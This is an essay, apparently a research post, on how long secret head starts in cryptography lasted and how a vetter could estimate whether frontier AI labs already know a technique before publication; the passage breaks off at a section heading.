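Cryptography is the design of codes that keep messages secret, and cryptanalysis is the work of breaking them. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the advanced research in secret. University researchers then began to publish their own work without knowing what the agencies had already discovered. Years later, disclosures by Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and a member of an IBM team showed that the two groups had made two of the field's best-known discoveries long before anyone published them. Outsiders can use the dates to measure how long each secret head start lasted, which they can't yet do for AI labs.

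### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a key, a secret they had agreed on beforehand. Armed forces had to distribute and guard huge numbers of keys. In the 1960s James Ellis of GCHQ was thinking about this problem. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it seemed obvious to everyone, including him, that secret communication was impossible without a shared secret, so nobody had any incentive to look for a way to do it.

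Ellis changed his mind when he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report by an unknown author. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. This needs no shared key because the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether coded messages could work in a similar way, and one night in bed he proved within minutes that they could. His proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build. He wrote it up in January 1970 and left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory.

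In November 1973, Clifford Cocks found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *M*, divides *M^N* by *N* and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows *P* and *Q* can recover *M* from the remainder, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find *P* and *Q* from a large *N*.

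For example, if *P* = 5 and *Q* = 7, then *N* is 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2^35 by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. To undo this step, the recipient needs an exponent that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 35 and divided by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1), or 24. An exponent of 11 works, and dividing 18^11 by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number.

Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, wrote up a different method in January 1974 and later thought of a simpler one, which lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public. They start from a public number *x*, and one chooses a secret number *a* while the other chooses a secret number *b*. One sends the remainder when *x^a* is divided by a large public number, and the other sends the remainder for *x^b*. Each raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again.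 Both get the remainder for *x^(ab)*, which is their key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford presented the general idea, which they called public-key cryptography, at a conference in June 1976. In November they published the same way of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the RSA method in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

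GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it released Ellis's history. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that Ellis had died a few days earlier. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education. An online copy of Simon Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) refers readers to doubts raised by Ross Anderson, a security researcher. In March 2016 GCHQ posted two of Ellis's original reports (Baker, 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*). These dated documents are much better evidence than an AI lab's remark that it already knew a technique, although they still come from the organisation claiming priority.

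### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The other discovery was a way to attack codes. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. DES uses a secret 56-bit key to scramble a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into the message and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

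Differential cryptanalysis compares two messages that differ in a known way. Mixing in the key flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1, so it flips the same bits in both messages and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In one S-box, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, when an even spread would be two. An attacker gets many pairs of chosen messages encrypted and looks for those whose differences followed the most likely path through the rounds. These pairs reveal parts of the key.

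Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. DES itself, which has 16 rounds, remained hard to break. Their later attack on it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which the attacker would have had to get the target's own machine to encrypt.

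Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. He had helped design DES, and his team at IBM knew of the attack by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack to other countries. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), changes that the NSA suggested appear to have made DES more resistant to the attack. However, DES also ended up with a much shorter key than IBM's original design.

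The S-box tables were public, and by September 1976 Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and others had worked out several of the rules behind them. But the attack that those rules guarded against stayed out of the open literature for more than a decade, and many people suspected that IBM was hiding a weakness. Outsiders who inspect an open-weight model such as gpt-oss are in a similar position, since they can see the designers' choices but not the knowledge behind them.

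### How long the head starts lasted

| Discovery | Earliest secret date | First publication | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 (Williamson's report) | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | About 16 years |

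According to Ellis, Williamson wrote his report long after he had the idea, so his head start is uncertain. The report also came two months after Diffie and Hellman's conference talk, so its date alone can't prove that he worked independently.

These cases probably make secret head starts look shorter than they typically are. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal secrets only when secrecy no longer has any benefit, which usually means after outsiders have caught up. If an agency made a discovery in 1980 that nobody has repeated, the discovery would not appear in the table. Even harmless records can take decades to emerge. In 2021 the NSA released a 1996 internal history of its reaction to academic cryptography (Schneier 2021, *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*).

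The secret organisations also missed things. In October 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a public-key method based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis says that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it, although methods of this kind turned out to be weak. More importantly, IBM's designers, who had a 16-year lead on the differential attack, apparently did not fully prepare DES for linear cryptanalysis. Mitsuru Matsui developed this attack in the early 1990s. It needs less text than the differential attack and does not require the attacker to choose that text. A stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to it, but as far as Coppersmith remembers, the team had no such rule.

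IBM used what it knew by building its defence into a product that banks and governments relied on. GCHQ, by contrast, is usually thought to have made little use of public-key cryptography, though Ellis's history can't confirm this because he deliberately left out applications. Companies that needed to protect their data couldn't use GCHQ's secret reports. The published version of public-key cryptography became the basis of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the American Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and Ellis doesn't claim that GCHQ had thought of those.

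So in 1976 a leading intelligence agency already knew what Diffie and Hellman were about to publish, but knowing this would have helped very little in predicting the paper's effect on everyone else.

### The NSA's voluntary review

The NSA worried that public research would expose weaknesses in American codes or prompt other countries to replace codes the agency could read. In 1977 one of its employees warned the IEEE, an engineering association, by letter that speakers at a coming symposium on cryptography risked prosecution under arms export law. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that universities would defend the speakers in court. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison.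 It gave no reason, and withdrew the order after protests.

The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, at the NSA's request, to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not assess the need for secrecy without access to classified information. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary procedure instead, which Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*:

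1. Authors send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they send it to a journal.
2. The NSA promptly returns the paper with any changes, deletions or delays that it wants, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

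Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissenting report. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about particular code systems, and that a voluntary procedure could lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought that two of them, about 4%, affected national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with everyone involved. But the agency still feared that a single "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could slip through, and it expected this to become more likely as more people entered the field. The low rate of objections doesn't rule out that risk, because most of the possible harm might come from one paper in several hundred.

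Accounts differ on how well the procedure worked. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argues that it had already failed, and quotes a 1982 book that claims researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The book's claim seems exaggerated for the early period, since Wallerstein estimates that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 1996 the National Research Council wrote that the procedure, planned as a two-year experiment, was still in effect and that the NSA had asked for only a few changes. But the Council didn't say how many authors still took part, and the NSA would also have asked for few changes if hardly anyone submitted papers.

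The field had in any case outgrown the procedure. By 1984 universities across the United States were teaching cryptography and many businesses were entering the market. Biham and Shamir worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where an informal agreement between American academics and an American agency had little force.

### Why an objection gives something away

The NSA could seldom explain an objection without revealing secrets. If it asked an author to remove a method of attack, the author would learn that the method probably worked, and perhaps that the NSA used or feared it. IBM had faced the same problem with DES, because it could not defend its design choices without describing the attack they were meant to resist.

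Withholding the reasons for an objection does only a little to protect the secret. Suppose that 5% of papers touch on something the NSA wants to protect, and that it objects to half of those and to 1% of the rest. It would object to about 3% of all papers, close to the actual rate. An author who received an unexplained objection could still raise the probability that the paper touched on something the NSA wanted to protect from 5% to 72%. These figures are invented, but any reviewer who rarely objects has this problem. The NSA could have disguised its real objections by also objecting to harmless papers, but this would have delayed research needlessly and driven authors away from a voluntary procedure.

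Refusing to answer can be just as revealing. After Coppersmith's paper, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and Coppersmith stayed silent, according to the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. His silence is strong evidence of a stronger attack if he would readily have denied finding one when that was true, but it is no evidence if he would have refused either way. An insider who wants to protect a secret therefore has to refuse such questions even when there is nothing to hide. Lab employees asked to vet an AI paper would have the same difficulty, since asking the author to hold it back would suggest that the technique works at large scale.

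If the NSA already knew a technique, that could be a strong reason to keep it out of print, because publication would give it to countries that lacked it. Those who expect AI papers to do little harm draw the opposite conclusion from prior knowledge, arguing that the labs already know the techniques. But the NSA's reasoning also applies to AI whenever one lab has a technique and its rivals do not.

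### How AI differs

Wallerstein thought the NSA's procedure might not suit other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and one technically expert agency that used the results itself. AI research has no equivalent agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete with each other, and none of them can say what the others know. A reviewer from one lab would also see an outsider's technique before rival labs did, and might gain by recommending a delay. Another obstacle is the number of AI papers, which exceeded 900,000 in 2025.

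Secrets are also harder to keep when people change jobs. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson received no public credit for more than 20 years after outsiders had published the same ideas. AI researchers often move between competing companies, as Łukasz Kaiser did when he left Google for OpenAI. Rivals can also learn what is possible from a company's products, even when the company keeps its method secret.

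The visible gaps in AI are therefore much shorter. DeepMind published speculative decoding less than three months after Google Research, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The true head starts could be longer, because these gaps are between public releases and a lab may have had its method well before then. Still, a 16-year lead like IBM's would be very hard to keep in AI. A frontier lab also has a stronger motive than GCHQ had to use what it finds, because a working efficiency technique saves it money.

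## Which techniques leading labs tend to have first

In most cases so far, somebody at a large organisation had at least part of the idea before the paper that made it famous came out. There is much less evidence that a frontier lab was already using the technique.

| Case | First known discoverer | Prior knowledge | Prior use | What the public paper added | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
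| FlashAttention (2022) | NVIDIA and Google for the parts, Stanford for the combination | Google had published exact attention in blocks | None known for fast attention on long texts | Fast code for long texts | Good on knowledge, weak on use |
| Speculative decoding (2022–23) | Google Brain for the idea, Google Research and DeepMind for the exact rule | Both Alphabet teams had the rule | Tests at Google, no known product | The exact rule, then a test on a large model | Good for Alphabet, absent for other labs |
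| DeepSeek's methods (2024–25) | Google for mixtures of experts, DeepSeek for MLA | Rivals claimed to know much of it | Mixtures of experts at Google, reinforcement learning for reasoning at OpenAI | MLA, and detailed recipes for the rest | Mixed, since the claims came from competitors |
| Muon (2024) | Jordan, after several close relatives | Google had published Shampoo | Something similar at Google | A simpler method and a credible test | Good for Google, very weak for OpenAI |
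| Attention sinks and YaRN in gpt-oss (2023) | University and independent researchers | Possible at OpenAI | None known | Tuned settings and an explanation of a common failure | Strong on later use, weak on origin |
| Looped transformers (2018–25) | Google | A co-inventor later joined OpenAI | None known | Success with billions of parameters | Weak, mostly press reports |
| Cryptography (1976–90) | GCHQ and IBM | Dated reports and a designer's account | IBM built its defence into DES | The methods, for everyone else | Strong |

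### What the cases have in common

Google researchers had published a forerunner in five of the six machine-learning cases: exact attention in blocks, drafting several tokens at once, mixtures of experts, Shampoo and the first looped transformer. Google may be the lab most likely to know a technique already, but this pattern could also reflect how much of its research it published in those years, since similar work at a more secretive lab would not appear in the public record. Google's rivals could also read these forerunners, so the published work was not secret knowledge that only Google had.

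Only two of these cases include good evidence that a frontier lab had a working technique that outsiders lacked. OpenAI released o1-preview four months before DeepSeek released R1, and Google disclosed a method related to Muon before Muon existed. In the other cases, the public release supplied what was needed to make a known idea usable, such as FlashAttention's fast code.

Most of the outsiders' discoveries also needed few resources. The main speed tests of FlashAttention and the contest that produced Muon each used eight chips, and Xiao began his work on attention sinks as an intern. Training a model to reason, however, requires a strong base model, which few organisations could afford to train.

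These cases are a biased sample because they are famous successes. Suppose labs already use the techniques in 60 of every 100 sound papers. If a paper becomes famous only when large developers take up its technique afterwards, the famous papers all come from the other 40. Someone who studied only the famous papers would find no prior use. They would also overestimate what an ordinary paper changes, because many of the other 40 techniques fail on large models or go unnoticed. The cryptography cases have the opposite bias, since they are known only because the secret discoverers came forward. A handful of cases therefore can't show how often labs have a technique first.

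### Compute and technique in 809 models

If a lab had many valuable secrets, its models ought to do better than other models trained with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected it for guessing, and fitted this equation:

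*log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which multiplies those odds by about 2.2. The period effect covers progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect covers what one company does better or worse than others with the same compute, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. An effect's compute-equivalent gain is 10 raised to the power of the effect divided by 0.79, so Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41 is equivalent to about 60 times the compute.

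The best model in the first part of the sample was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 30%. The best in the last part was GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. The score's log-odds rose by 2.5. The extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute, which subtracted 1.3. By this method, compute accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90% at the frontier.

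Among smaller models, the developer mattered far more. NVIDIA and Microsoft were about 60 times as efficient as small developers, compared with about 10 times for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 6 for Google and 2.3 for DeepSeek. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not statistically significant. The published margin of error for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, so the study can't establish whether OpenAI's methods were better than anyone else's.

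DeepSeek's low figure also suggests that these numbers measure something other than the techniques in its papers. Mertens and colleagues' "secret sauce" includes good data and the use of a larger model as a teacher. The most efficient model they found at one low level of performance was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which needed a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to reach that level. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as its teacher, and the compute estimate appears to cover only the retraining. Any developer that already has a large model can make small ones look very efficient this way.

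The compute figures have other problems. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a mixture of experts such as DeepSeek-V3, counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate the compute 18-fold. For large closed models, they found only a website's estimates. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Their results were similar without the website's estimates, but excluding those estimates removes the large closed models, which matter most here.

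They also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1. When these were included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor. One would expect this if reinforcement learning for reasoning was a valuable technique that OpenAI had first.

The result for the frontier is consistent with techniques mattering a lot and labs having many secrets. Compute explains so much partly because it varied so much. Labs' developer effects would be equal if they all used the same excellent techniques, and similar if they had different secrets of similar value. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialisation and luck, but it may also mean that companies don't use everything they know in every model.

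### Which improvements were large

Some techniques improve efficiency far more than others. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to reconstruct that figure from separate innovations.

They started with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. They tested activation functions, ways of marking a token's position, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimizers on a small transformer. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The techniques also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (the networks that preceded transformers), multiply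 to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A lab that already uses many good techniques may therefore gain less from adding another than the paper describing it reports.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 at a fairly high error to 29 at a lower one. They extended the fitted curves to the budgets of 2023 and arrived at three factors:

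*352 (LSTMs to transformers) × 3.7 (the Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else)*

The factors multiply to about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a log scale. The older and newer versions of the transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the other changes tested seem to give about the same small gain at every scale.

The 88% depends on a very long extrapolation. The curves begin at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 budget is over a million times larger. A small error in the LSTM curve could change the factor of 352 considerably. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25%, the two large changes still made up most of the gain. Researchers have also had much less practice tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and perhaps better data or many small innovations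 that nobody tested explain the gap.

The study stops in 2023, before MLA and Muon were introduced. It and the study by Mertens and colleagues both measure the amount of arithmetic done during training, so neither would directly capture the gains from FlashAttention or speculative decoding.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow about 4.1-fold a year, which helps put a typical paper's gain in proportion. At that rate, a lab that lacked a technique with a 1.1-fold gain could make up for it with about three and a half weeks of budget growth. Making up for the 1.9-fold gain that Moonshot reported for Muon would take five and a half months.

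Both of the large gains came from what is now Google DeepMind's parent company, whose researchers published them. A leading developer therefore had the most valuable techniques first, and publishing them had a large effect because other developers didn't have them. DeepMind has since adopted stricter publication rules, so a discovery of that size might now stay private for longer.

A university group could have seen that the transformer was promising, because its 29-fold advantage appeared in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The Chinchilla correction would have been much harder to find without a large budget.

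### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into model size. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times as large but use only about 3.5 times as much text. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that the two should grow in equal proportion, so the same developer would make the model ten times as large and use ten times as much text.

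DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, to work out how best to divide compute between model size and training data. It then tested the resulting rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used roughly the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

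According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to three causes. His team used small models, did not count the parameters that turn words into lists of numbers, and gave every training run the same warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises. The two rules give similar efficiency in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the difference grows with compute. For most amounts of compute that developers use today, it is still less than a factor of 10.

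*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post whose writer claims no expertise in the subject, suggests two reasons the correction took so long. The mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. Both seem plausible, but a careful group might have noticed the problems with the parameter count and the warm-up by testing small models. Without a test like Chinchilla, the group would still have struggled to persuade a large developer to change plans.

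It is not publicly known whether another lab found the mistake first. Gundlach and colleagues note that it is unclear which rule the developers of many models followed. Published model sizes and token counts offer some clues. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on 1.1, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Google's PaLM, announced about a week after DeepMind's paper, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. PaLM's developers had the same parent company as DeepMind, but evidently they either didn't learn of the correction in time or chose not to use it.

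Outsiders can't make the same comparison for GPT-4 because its size is secret. Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2020 paper, later helped found Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both had close links to the original research, but they would also have had to doubt their own result.

### What makes a lab likely to know

The amount of compute needed to make a discovery matters most for results like Chinchilla. AI companies use more of their compute for experiments than for training their final models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a discovery takes hundreds of training runs, a frontier lab will probably make it first because few others have enough compute to try. But a university group considering whether to publish has made its discovery with the compute it had. If a discovery takes little compute, many people could have made it, including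 people at the labs, but the labs have no special advantage. Whether a lab already has the result then depends on whether anybody there looked for it.

Labs are also more likely to know how a technique behaves in large models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some techniques may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments and prove useful only with more compute. A university group would therefore discard a technique that a lab would keep after testing it at a larger scale. A lab may also know that an impressive small-scale result disappears in larger models, in which case a paper reporting that result would not help it.

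A lab that can test a technique won't necessarily use it. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may stick to familiar methods because a failed experiment costs far more when the training run is many times larger. Developers with less compute have more reason to risk trying something that could save a lot of it. This would help explain why Moonshot used Muon in its main model within a year. A vetter who hears that a lab "must have tried" a technique should still ask whether the lab took the risk of using it.

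Commercial incentive is a good guide to which techniques a lab has first when the lab is already paying for the problem. For example, two Alphabet teams found the exact rule for speculative decoding just as generating text with large models was becoming expensive. But the incentive has to be specific to the problem. NVIDIA had little reason to speed up attention on long texts while popular models worked with short ones, and American labs had less need than DeepSeek to reduce communication between chips.

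Labs are less likely to have looked for techniques whose main purpose earns them little. For example, few people at a frontier lab may have worked on training methods that make small models easier to inspect. If another group develops such a method and it also makes large models cheaper to train, the labs' commercial interest in cheap training would be a poor reason to assume that they already had it.

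In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds its own ways to get more from its compute, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some about 2, and a very few about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post that quotes this passage, suggests that he may be counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its maximum speed instead of 60%. If engineers then restore the 60%, they make the cluster 1.5 times as fast, but the company is no more efficient than it was before buying the chips.

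Even if the post is right, Amodei's account supports the view that a lab probably has something comparable to many small improvements. It doesn't show that different labs have found the same ones.

### Why one lab's knowledge may stay there

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways valuable methods could leak out of a lab, from hacking to bribery. It draws on the judgement of 20 experts. Some ideas are so short that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, and participants in RAND's workshop gave the transformer's attention mechanism as an example. The experts considered former employees a risk that even an amateur could exploit.

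Even if ideas leak easily, the leading labs may not all know the same things. The experts judged which leaks are feasible, but the report doesn't measure how often methods have moved between labs. It also describes several properties that make some methods much harder to learn about than others.

One factor is whether outsiders can detect the technique from the product. Anyone who used o1-preview could see that it reasoned before it answered, so rivals knew at once that this was possible. Users can't tell whether a model was trained with an optimizer such as Muon. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) would be almost as hard to detect, since a low price for long texts could have many causes.

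A technique's size also affects how easily it spreads to other labs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. A departing employee can remember the trick but not the code, so rivals may learn an idea without the details of how to implement it.

Methods also vary in how long they stay valuable. Some give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them or something better replaces them, and these may never reach another lab. Others may remain unique for years.

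Labs may also start to keep more information from their own staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of security that increasingly divide information between teams. In their example, a researcher who works on training data wants to know about a colleague's secret training recipe. At the first level, she can read the whole recipe in the company's files. At the second, the other team gives her a summary of the part she needs. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her question goes through an administrator.

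At a lab with the stricter security levels, an employee could honestly say that a technique was new to them even though another team was using it, and a former employee's memory would be weaker evidence for the same reason. The report does not recommend a level, and it warns that the highest ones would greatly change how labs work. It gives a vetter reason to expect that asking around will become less useful as security improves.

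### Who gains from efficiency

Whether better techniques help small developers catch up depends partly on who already has them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers who invest most usually keep their lead. Greater efficiency improves their models too (the performance effect), so they reach new capabilities first and may be the only ones selling them for a while.

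Pilz and colleagues describe an exception they call a performance ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so extra compute added little value and more efficient methods mainly helped those who were behind. However, even a tiny lead can remain valuable where only the winner profits, as in high-speed trading. Their model is conceptual, and they don't measure how often each situation occurs.

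The model's assumption that labs have equal access to techniques makes a big difference, and the paper acknowledges that large developers may have private ones. Suppose a large lab has ten times as much compute as a small one, and a technique doubles what a lab can do with its compute. The table compares the two labs' effective compute, which is their compute multiplied by the gains from their techniques.

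| Before publication | Large lab's advantage before | After both adopt the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab has the technique | 10 | 10 |
| Only the large lab has it | 20 | 10 |
| Only the small lab has it | 5 | 10 |
| Neither has it, and the small lab gains only a factor of 1.2 | 10 | 16.7 |

If the large lab already uses the technique, publication narrows its lead without improving its models. If American labs lacked MLA, DeepSeek's position resembled the third row, and publishing gave away an advantage over richer rivals. The last row describes a scale-dependent technique. Gundlach and colleagues think the most important advances usually fit this pattern, and conclude that algorithmic progress has helped the largest developers more than the small ones.

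Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies and makers of open-weight models can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute by inventing better techniques. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Frontier labs can afford more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even allowing for the cost of living. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the best-known advances, such as reasoning models. This last argument is limited because the best-known advances may not be typical, and because both companies employed a large share of the field's researchers.

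Copying helps small developers, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's output gives small developers a better chance of catching up, and might reduce the compute they need severalfold. It describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out that a major breakthrough could close the gap.

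Large labs can also copy published techniques. Epoch AI writes that they still follow the academic literature, which they would have little reason to do if they already knew everything in it. Publishing a technique that no lab has would therefore probably help large labs too, as in the first row of the table.

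## How a vetter can estimate whether labs already know a technique

Suppose a university group has a method for training small language models that people can inspect. In models with up to a billion parameters, it also cuts training compute by a fifth, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. The group asks a vetter whether publishing the method would speed up the frontier labs.

The vetter can't look inside the labs but can combine several pieces of weak evidence into a probability. It makes sense to start with the quicker steps, which are splitting the paper into its parts, picking a base rate, searching for traces of the technique and estimating the resources the discovery required. Consulting lab staff and running a rediscovery test take longer and could leak the method, so they come last.

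### Idea, recipe and evidence

A lab may know a paper's idea but not its recipe, or know both but have no evidence that the method works in large models. The vetter should therefore estimate separately whether the lab has the idea, the recipe and the evidence.

In the example, the idea takes two sentences to explain. The recipe is a training schedule with carefully tuned settings, and the evidence covers models only up to a billion parameters. A frontier lab would learn the idea and some settings for small models, but not whether the method works at its own scale.

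An early experiment with AI agents (models that work on a task by themselves and run code) illustrates how much a recipe can add. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents a record-holding program from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, and asked them to match the next record. Agents built on reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 usually fell short of that record, even with a detailed explanation of the code changes. Agents have since become much better at engineering, so a lab can now rebuild a missing recipe more easily.

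### Choosing a starting rate

A vetter would ideally start from the share of similar techniques that a given lab was already using at the time of publication, but nobody outside the labs has the data to calculate it.

The speedrun offers a rough substitute. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, sorted 77 of the contest's records by where their ideas came from. It classed about a quarter as inventions, including only one of the first 20 (Muon) and a third of the later ones. The other records imported or adapted existing work. Inventions made training 1.6 times as fast, imported ideas 6.7 times and adapted ideas 3 times, so inventions account for only about 14% of the improvement on a log scale.

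Most of the techniques that sped up training in the contest had therefore been published before anyone tried them there. If the vetter finds the paper's idea in earlier publications, every lab has had the chance to read it, and the vetter should concentrate on the recipe and the evidence. But the contest uses a very small model, and its records omit failed attempts. Entrants were also free to borrow ideas, whereas a group publishing a paper usually believes it has something new.

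If an idea does seem new, the vetter has to guess the chance that a particular lab already uses it or an equally good substitute, since either would leave the lab little to gain. A lab was clearly using the technique first in only a few of the famous cases, but techniques that the labs lacked are more likely to become famous. Amodei's statement that frontier companies regularly find their own small improvements suggests that the chance is higher than those cases imply. A starting estimate anywhere from 20% to 60% seems defensible, and the example below uses 40%.

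### Searching for traces

The available evidence depends on the kind of technique. An open-weight model can reveal an architectural technique such as attention sinks, but not an optimizer such as Muon. Technical reports occasionally mention training methods, as Google's did for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Public code, conference talks and the past work of newly hired researchers are also worth checking.

Patent applications have reliable dates, but patent offices usually publish them only 18 months after filing. A company also has little reason to patent a training method if it could never detect a rival using it.

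Some evidence proves only that a lab has seen an idea. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI's write-up of its public contest for efficient small models, highlights nine entries. One repeated two of the model's layers, and OpenAI calls it the first accepted entry to make this work effectively. OpenAI staff have therefore studied that design, but this doesn't show what they did with it afterwards.

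Finding no public evidence that a lab uses a training method should lower the estimate only slightly, because labs rarely disclose how they train their models. If a lab that uses the method would leave a findable trace 10% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability that the lab uses it from 40% to about 38%. An empty search would lower the estimate much more for an architectural feature at a company that regularly releases open-weight models.

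### What the discovery cost and who wanted it

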